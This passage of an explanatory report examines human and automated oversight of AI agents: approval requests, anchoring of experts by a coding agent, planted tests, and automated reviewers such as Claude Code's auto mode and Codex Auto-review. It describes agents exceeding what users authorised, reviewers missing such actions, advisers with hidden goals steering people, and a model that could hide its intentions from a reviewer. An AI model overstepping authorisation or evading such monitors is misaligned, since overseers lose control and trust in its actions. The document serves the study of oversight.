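| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
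| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the conventional prompt to 75.8% with the ledger, and the wrongful refusal rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. Calculated from these rates, d′ rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8, so people got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and did not merely become more suspicious.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts, since d′ was already about 1.6 with the chronological log. The effect of reorganising those facts is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and participants, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which includes no effect. The evidence that the ledger saves time, about five seconds per decision, is a little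 better, because the interval just excludes zero.

The ledger also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In these cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram might work better.

Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, and overseers may read the ledger less carefully when unsafe requests are rare. The ledger was also tested with facts about an action's history rather than an agent's account of its own doubts. The study supports giving people something specific to check, but it doesn't show that an agent can identify what to check.

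### Showing missing evidence as missing

Behind the ledger is a monitor that records what the agent does and where the contents of each file came from. It never relies on the agent's own description. For each proposed action, it returns one of three verdicts:

- "Unknown" means that the record of earlier steps is too incomplete to judge the action.
- "Violation" means that the record is complete and the combined effect would break the user's restriction.
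- "Allowed" means that the record is complete and the monitor found no violation.

The monitor checks for missing evidence first, so it never treats a gap in the record as permission. A system with only two verdicts would have to classify a gap as either safe or dangerous.

In a test on 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. When the researchers removed part of the record and blocked every "unknown" action, agents completed only 76.7% of their legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these actions to a person instead, with a statement of what evidence is missing. Their volunteers never saw the verdicts, so the study did not test whether people would handle "unknown" well.

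The same distinction matters for the database deletion. If the agent reports that no backup from last night exists, the person has a reason to make a backup before deleting anything. If it reports that it has no access to the backup server, that is a reason to phone the administrator. "No recent backup found" could mean either, so an agent that reported only that would leave the person unsure which to do.

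### Longer requests and false confidence

The median decision took twice as long with the ledger as with a conventional prompt, and participants' ratings of their workload rose from 27 to 43 out of 100. The extra 17 seconds per request would add up to almost an hour over 200 requests. That is worthwhile if the requests are for deletions that could waste 40 hours each. But people would probably stop reading the details if they had to approve hundreds of routine commands in a coding session, so detailed requests make most sense when there are few of them.

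A clear, well-organised request may also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used the agent's ordinary log and missed small errors with large effects. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only half of the participants in those cases noticed.

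The second study compared three formats for summarising finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant preferred the list because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other formats made the agent seem more confident than was justified.

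In the third study, the researchers added a list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark those that were unknown, and a red cross those that the evidence contradicted. People judged 77.1% of answers correctly with this design and 72.9% with the ordinary log, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.82 out of 7 instead of 3.64.

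The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the list by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by using a separate recorder, but they haven't tested what people do when the ledger is wrong.

A list of unknowns has the same weakness, because it can contain only the doubts the agent has. If an agent hasn't noticed that its matching rule ignores dates of birth, it won't mention the problem, and a request with three carefully described doubts looks complete. Two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study became suspicious when an answer came with few or no assumptions, but other overseers might find a short list reassuring.

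Agents could also learn to produce doubts that sound sensible but mean little. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that the possibilities a model lists should reflect what it actually considers likely, not what usually appears in similar texts. If every request ended with "some records may be exceptions", overseers would soon skip that line. Specific counts are harder to fake and easier to check. They also show how many cases are in doubt, whereas "some matches may be relatives" could refer to one pair or a thousand.

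### The deletion request, with its unknowns

With invented figures, and after the agent has compared the dates of birth itself, the request might read:

Suppose an agent told to move a customer database to a new system asks for approval to permanently delete 4,120 apparent duplicates, although its instructions did not mention deleting records. If the deletion is wrong, staff will need about 40 hours to repair the damage, and the newest backup the agent can see is nine days old. The request should state what the agent does not know. It cannot tell whether 247 of the pairs belong to the same person, because they match on name and address but at least one record in each pair has no date of birth. The other 3,873 pairs match on all three. The agent also does not know whether a backup from last night exists, because it has no access to the backup server, but the database administrator can check.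 Finally, it does not know whether the person wants to delete the duplicates or archive them, so the request should offer four options: archive all 4,120, delete 3,873 and keep 247, delete all 4,120, or delete nothing.

The message contains no overall probability, and it offers more options than "approve" and "refuse". Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted this kind of choice when the agent interrupted them for permission. The overseer also doesn't have to resolve every doubt. Opening all 247 uncertain pairs at a minute each would take about four hours, but keeping them takes no time and leaves the new database with at most 247 surplus records, which somebody can remove later.

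## The case for having the overseer judge first

When an agent lists its doubts in a request, the overseer still sees what it proposes to do. Some researchers think the proposal influences the overseer most. Someone who reads a sensible case for deleting 4,120 records will probably assess that case instead of forming their own view of the records. If so, the order in which the overseer and agent give their judgements matters more than how the agent words its confidence, and overseers should commit to a judgement before they see the agent's.

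Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

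In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial of whether its coding agent influences experts in this way. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that people usually assume experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work. To test this assumption, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with Claude Code (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

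KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, describes the task. The analysts spent about an hour estimating the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. Each analyst had to make four analytical choices before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists all five decisions, each with two defensible options:

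| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels, with adjustments | Compare farms' changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about any of this.

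On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's support therefore raised an option's share by about 72 percentage points, from about 14% when the agent supported the other option to about 86%. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

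The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore change a recommendation without arguing for it, by influencing the choices that lead up to it.

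When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

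The agent did not need to deceive the analysts to influence them. According to the researchers, quoted in KIberblick, its influence came from "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one, and in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### Analysts who had already taken a side

The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, probably often before the analyst had an opinion. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

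Since a coin flip set the agent's preference, it would agree with about half of these analysts at first. They would then end up on its side roughly 77% of the time, which is lower than 86% but still well above the 50% expected if they had judged independently. The comparison is rough, because analysts who stated a view early may have differed from the rest. Also, nobody asked them to record a judgement with reasons, as the proposal requires. The trial therefore doesn't test judging first, but it suggests that people readily abandon a first judgement.

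Another experiment supports this. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI adviser. They faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. One adviser was neutral, and two had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option.

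The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that participants would prefer the worse option roughly five to eight times, even though everyone had recorded ratings beforehand. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. For the financial decisions, 86.8% called one helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

People may give up their views to an AI partly because they don't argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in trying to persuade it.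 An interface that records the overseer's first judgement could therefore also ask for a reason before the overseer changes it.

### Defensible choices and dangerous actions

By coincidence, the same share of testers, 86%, approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's earlier experiment. Those approvals were clearly mistakes, but the analysts were choosing between two defensible options, so their trial doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes.

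Their work also improved with the agent's help. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who refused all help to stay independent would probably have produced a worse analysis.

People may be harder to influence when an action is dangerous, because they can often find evidence against it. For example, an overseer who discovers that two "duplicate" customers have different dates of birth has a good reason to refuse the deletion. Sabour and colleagues found that advice can lead people to options that are worse by the scenario's own criteria, but choosing a poor fitness tracker is very different from approving the loss of a database.

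KIberblick points out that reviewers who look only for errors won't detect an agent's influence on a defensible decision. When the researchers gave an agent no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, they could all reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement.

The trial may overstate how strongly ordinary agents influence people, because its agent was instructed to take sides. It used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had two years of experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

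The database migration involves both kinds of decision. Deciding whether two records are duplicates when one lacks a date of birth is a judgement call, and permanently deleting them without a recent backup is dangerous. If the agent settles the first question itself and asks only about the deletion, the list of 4,120 records already reflects its judgement.

### Three ways to make people think first

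Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves when they make a decision. The system can prompt people for an answer before showing advice, delay the advice, or show it only on request.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested all three in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would contain fewer carbohydrates but taste similar. Compared with two ordinary designs that showed the AI's recommendation and explanation straight away, the forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, the tendency to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong.

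However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a developer who chose between these designs by user satisfaction would tend to pick one that lets more errors through. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs than others did.

A later study, published by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in 2022, had less encouraging results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some could see its findings from the start, while others had to give a provisional answer first. Those who answered first took no longer, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

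For approval requests, a similar effect would raise both the catch rate and the wrongful refusal rate, perhaps without improving overseers' ability to tell good actions from bad ones. That could still be worthwhile, depending on how long errors take to repair. If the catch rate rises from 60% to 75% and the wrongful refusal rate from 10% to 19.5%, d′ stays the same. Among 200 requests with ten errors, the overseer would catch 1.5 more errors but refuse 18 more sound actions. If each error takes 40 hours to repair and each wrongful refusal wastes one hour, the change saves 60 hours and wastes 18. If each error takes only ten hours to repair, the change saves 15 hours and still wastes 18.

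Cognitive forcing is hard to apply to a request for approval, because the request has to say what the agent proposes. An agent can avoid this by asking earlier, before it makes a proposal. For the migration, the overseer could see a sample of the 247 pairs that lack a date of birth and record whether to delete, archive or keep them. The software would reveal the agent's recommendation only afterwards. If the overseer and the agent disagreed, the agent could give the best argument for each option. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest both asking for the person's view first and arguing for both sides.

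Judging first doesn't work for a shell command, because the overseer has to see the command to judge it. But the software can still ask the overseer a question about it. Mitchell and colleagues propose prompts such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" for high-stakes moments. A simple delay is less promising because it failed in the research on rare targets.

### Requests planted as tests

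An overseer who has stopped paying attention can type "looks fine" into a box as easily as click "approve". Airports face a similar problem with baggage screeners, who rarely see a real weapon, so screening software inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on this practice to support planting known errors among an agent's requests. The organisation could give an overseer who misses them a break, a different task or more training.

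Anthropic's dangerous command was a test of this kind, and each tester saw it once. Planting tests regularly would measure the catch rate over time. It would also raise the share of requests that should be refused, which should counter the low-prevalence effect.

Measuring one person's catch rate takes many tests, though. For a catch rate h and n tests, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n).

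If an overseer catches 60% of errors, ten tests give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, which is too wide to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Reducing the margin to ten points takes about 92 tests, so an organisation would need to combine results across a whole team or over many months.

The tests also need to be fair. Suppose a planted request contains 4,120 pairs of records, of which 247 belong to different people. A careful overseer who opens 30 pairs at random has a 16% chance of seeing only genuine duplicates, so missing the error would not prove that the overseer was careless. If every pair were obviously wrong, the test would show only whether the overseer had looked at all. Varied tests are also better, because planted targets in earlier experiments mostly helped people find similar targets.

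If each planted deletion takes half an hour to review, ten of them take five hours. If there are also ten real errors that would each take 40 hours to repair, the tests save as much time as they take once they raise the catch rate by 1.25 percentage points. They would be harder to justify for mistakes that take a few minutes to fix.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to evaluate staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. An overseer whose pay depended on catching planted errors might refuse anything unusual. To detect this, the organisation would also need to track wrongful refusals.

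A planted request must also do no harm if the overseer approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment. If the overseer refuses, the software should explain that it was a test and show the real request.

### Keeping the overseer's skills

Mitchell and colleagues believe that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills it requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less they know about the situation when they have to take over. For this reason, they want developers and employers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the agent's capabilities, and propose six groups of measures:

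| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction | The overseer records a view first, or chooses whether to see the agent's advice |
| Decision design | The agent presents related actions as one batch, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring | The organisation plants errors and tracks whether review times fall |
| Training | Overseers regularly do the task without AI and practise spotting fluent mistakes |
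| Scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
| Roles | Reviewers have the right expertise and don't benefit from approving |

Breaks, rotation and planted errors have an advantage over friction because they still work when an overseer is too tired to notice their own judgement declining. Separating the roles would be harder with many coding agents because the overseer is usually the person who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues drew these ideas from earlier research and added a few of their own, but did not test them together.

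The evidence that expertise protects people is mixed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even if that meant finishing less.

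But experience did not reliably protect the analysts in Anthropic's trial. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the aid. Expertise may help people find an agent's mistakes without making them less open to its suggestions.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that search engines return results for people to evaluate, whereas agents take actions across many steps, which are harder to follow. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. They think better explanations would help, but say that people rarely read every detail and that an explanation can itself anchor their judgment.

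### Friction for a few decisions

One objection is that this friction would bring back the overload that made people stop reading. If a coding session has 200 requests and each takes an extra 20 seconds, the overseer loses more than an hour. People would soon fill in the box without thinking, or switch the feature off.

Supporters reply that overseers should judge first only on a few decisions. Anthropic's Claude Code can already reduce the number of requests by letting users review and edit a whole plan instead of approving each step. Dangerous actions may also be rare enough to allow a slower process. Cosmic, a software company, cites Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would include eight irreversible ones. Judging each of those independently for five minutes would take 40 minutes in total, compared with 83 hours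 for all 1,000.

But some reversible decisions also need independent judgement. The analysts could have reversed any of their four analytical choices, yet those choices largely determined the recommendation. In the database migration, the rule for matching records deserves the overseer's judgement as much as the deletion does, even though the agent can change the rule at any time before the deletion.

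Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest making such choices visible while the work is under way. They also want teams to decide in advance which choices need a person's judgement, and to set aside time for those. Turner would add a standing instruction for the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. But an agent can't point out a choice it hasn't noticed making, so somebody still needs to periodically check finished work for decisions nobody was asked about.

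## The case for automated review of routine actions

If people form an independent judgement on only a few decisions, something else has to handle the rest. Some developers want a separate model to review routine actions, rather than the acting agent or a tired person, while people keep control of plans, rules and high-stakes actions.

OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues for automated review of routine actions. The main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, so it is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only decides whether a proposed action should run, and developers can test and improve that decision on its own.

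OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, for the coding agent Codex in April 2026. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August. New interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order for handling each action. With a few exceptions, the first step that applies decides what happens:

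1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and an "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules that would permit almost anything, such as every command that starts with "python".
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, apart from protected files such as its own settings.
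3. A separate model, called the classifier, judges almost everything else, including most shell commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

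A few of the classifier's rules apply whatever the user wants, such as the rule against sending private data outside. Anthropic explains that a user can override most of the others with a message that describes the exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a code repository's history, but "force-push this branch" does. In the database example, the user asked for a migration and never mentioned deleting records, so the classifier would probably block the deletion.

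When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually receives the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The user gets a notification and can let Claude retry the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

### Why the reviewer does not read the agent's reasoning

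The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages, because the agent could persuade the classifier with a claim like "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also removes tool results, because hostile instructions usually arrive there. A separate check scans those results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

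Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse at catching overstepping actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest when it could read only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

But this design also hides the agent's honest doubts from the classifier. If the agent writes that 247 pairs of customer records lack a date of birth, the classifier doesn't see it, so it can't judge whether the records are duplicates, only whether the user authorised a deletion.

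A reviewer can get evidence without relying on the agent's account. Claude Code itself checks for unsaved changes to code before a command that would discard them, and tells the classifier what it finds. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a more general method, in which the command runs in a sandbox and the reviewer gets a short report of its actual effects. In one test, a user asked for a database migration, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The effects report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough evidence to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

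### Auto-review in Codex

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer judges only actions that need permission to go beyond those limits. It is itself a Codex agent, and it can look things up with read-only commands. The two systems differ mainly in how much their reviewers read:

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
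|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, network access and edits outside the project | Actions that go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, project instructions, tool calls | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| What it does not read | Agent's messages and reasoning, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| What the agent gets after a block | Usually the name of the rule | A written explanation |
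| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then prompts return | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then Codex stops the turn |

A Codex user can approve a blocked action for one retry, but the automated reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. The reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do.

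Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in approval requests with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the blocks and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have meant 720 requests instead of three.

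These figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic found that its classifier blocked far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did. It then compared the classifier with human review in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

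Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live company database. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These users chose whether to use auto mode, and they may have chosen it for safer work. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, describes turning off auto mode to work on live infrastructure and checking each tool call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can go badly wrong, and could contain more serious harm even if manual approval were the better check.

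The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session at different rates. Suppose they flag one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Then, out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, about 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions would be flagged and contain serious harm, so auto mode would look worse instead of better. Other differences could bias the comparison in favour of manual approval. For example, because Claude stops less often in auto mode, those sessions may contain more actions and so more chances for harm. The comparison offers some reassurance that auto mode is not much more dangerous in practice, but it can't show that auto mode prevented the harm.

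### Ambiguous requests on servers

Anthropic acknowledges that outside testers have got attacks past the classifier. An agent can also do more than the user authorized without an attack, when a request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on such requests with AmPermBench, a set of 128 server tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. For the request "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", the benchmark has a fixed list of the jobs Claude may cancel, and similar jobs for other tickets must be left alone.

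Claude attempted 142 actions that affected something outside the permitted list, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%). Of the 142, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The classifier checked the other 91 and blocked 27 of them (30%), about the same rate at which it blocked the permitted actions it checked (22 of 69, or 32%).

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two tests define an error differently. Anthropic used real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. AmPermBench counts any action on a target outside its list as an error, even if the harm is slight, and its permitted and forbidden targets are designed to look alike. Ji and colleagues also say the rates are not comparable.

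In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a retest with newer models and three products. Claude Code approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Codex 78 of 84 (93%) and Alibaba's Qwen Code 28 of 35 (80%). Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so these rates aren't a fair ranking.

Yang and colleagues also found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results, so a careful person with the same information would also have had to guess. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own.

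Stating the missing rules improved the reviewers' decisions, while using a stronger reviewer did not help for Codex or Qwen Code. With the rules stated, the share of forbidden actions that reviewers approved fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. Reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents started the tasks again with the rules in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

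Hiding tool results protects the reviewer from hostile text, but the retest showed that it also makes honest mistakes harder to catch. For example, a command to cancel a job by its number doesn't show who owns the job. In a shared test of nine models, reviewers who were given the rules approved 60% of forbidden cancellations when they couldn't read tool results and 4% when they could.

### Rules written in advance

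If missing rules cause so many errors, users could write some before the agent starts. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, told Vorwerck about setting auto mode to not approve messages to other people. A user can also tell Claude "don't push" in conversation, and the classifier will treat this as a reason to block pushes. But Anthropic warns that this limit can disappear if Claude Code later shortens the conversation, so a "deny" rule is safer.

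*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested permission rules set in advance, in an August 2026 study of 113 people who did not work in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on actions that a model escalated. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

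| Group | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Decided on escalated actions | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least. The difference from the group that decided on every action is statistically reliable, but the difference from the other group could be due to chance. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved what the agent proposed. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in their group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

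The categories were so broad that a rule about spending had to cover both the airport ride the task required and a lounge pass nobody had requested, which made "ask" a sensible choice. "Ask" was less sensible for private information, where every action overreached and "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never". The task was also simulated, so people may write stricter rules when their own money and messages are at stake.

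Advance rules may therefore work best when they are specific, like those in the retest by Yang and colleagues. But those rules were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answers. Users would have to think of their own.

The experiment also provides little evidence that people read more carefully when they get fewer requests. People who decided only on escalated actions saw ten prompts, seven of which were for overreaching actions, compared with seven of 18 for people who decided on everything. The first group still didn't block a larger share of the overreaching actions. However, the session lasted only a few minutes, so fatigue may not have had time to develop. The prompts also described each action in the same words in every group, so participants probably didn't learn why the model had escalated it.

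### What uncertainty signals can still do

An automated reviewer can send its low-confidence cases to a person. The study of user-written rules tested this with a model that sorted software tools into categories to determine which rule applied. With "never" rules, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced that to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model was confident about them. Confident mistakes are also the main weakness of letting an agent decide when to ask.

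A reviewer's doubt is useful only if it affects the decision. In one of the runs with stated rules, Codex's reviewer gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for nearly all of these approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or limited. Weighing doubt against possible harm is reasonable, but a user who had ruled out the action might disagree with the approval, so these are good cases to send to a person.

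Knowing why an action was blocked can also let an agent continue without asking the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the blocks it encounters. An agent may need only the name of a rule to try something else, but a person needs to know what triggered the block and what would make the action acceptable.

This matters most for the few requests that still reach a person. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, so users may come to expect false alarms and approve whatever follows. A request could instead include the reason the agent and the reviewer disagree. In the database example, the user would learn that the reviewer blocked the deletion because the user had asked only for a migration, that the agent is unsure about 247 of the pairs, and that the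 reviewer has not seen the agent's results.

An agent's doubts about what the user wants are most useful if it raises them before proposing an action. Auto mode discourages Claude from stopping to ask clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions clearly depend on it. But if the agent in the retest had asked whose experiment files to delete, the answer would have given it the missing rule. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits of a request are unclear, but did not measure how often this would interrupt people.

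## Can agents predict their own errors?

Attaching a probability to every approval request, or asking for approval only when uncertain, helps only if agents can tell their good actions from their bad ones. If they can't, the probabilities mislead the overseer, and agents take some bad actions without asking. Doubt about this ability is also one reason to have a separate model review routine actions.

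The property that matters most here is discrimination, usually measured by the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To see what the values in between are worth, take the 200 requests with ten errors again, and an overseer who has time to examine only the 50 with the lowest confidence. If the confidence reports for right and wrong actions follow bell curves of equal width, the overseer will review about this many of the ten errors:

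| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reviewed | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

### Predicting 77% and succeeding 22% of the time

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, published in February 2026, tested three coding models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software changes. For each task, one agent wrote the change, and other agents using the same model estimated the chance that it would work. The estimating agents could read files but not run code. Some estimated before the work began, using the task description and existing code, some partway through, and some after seeing the finished change. A final group also saw the finished change but was told to look for bugs before estimating.

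| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
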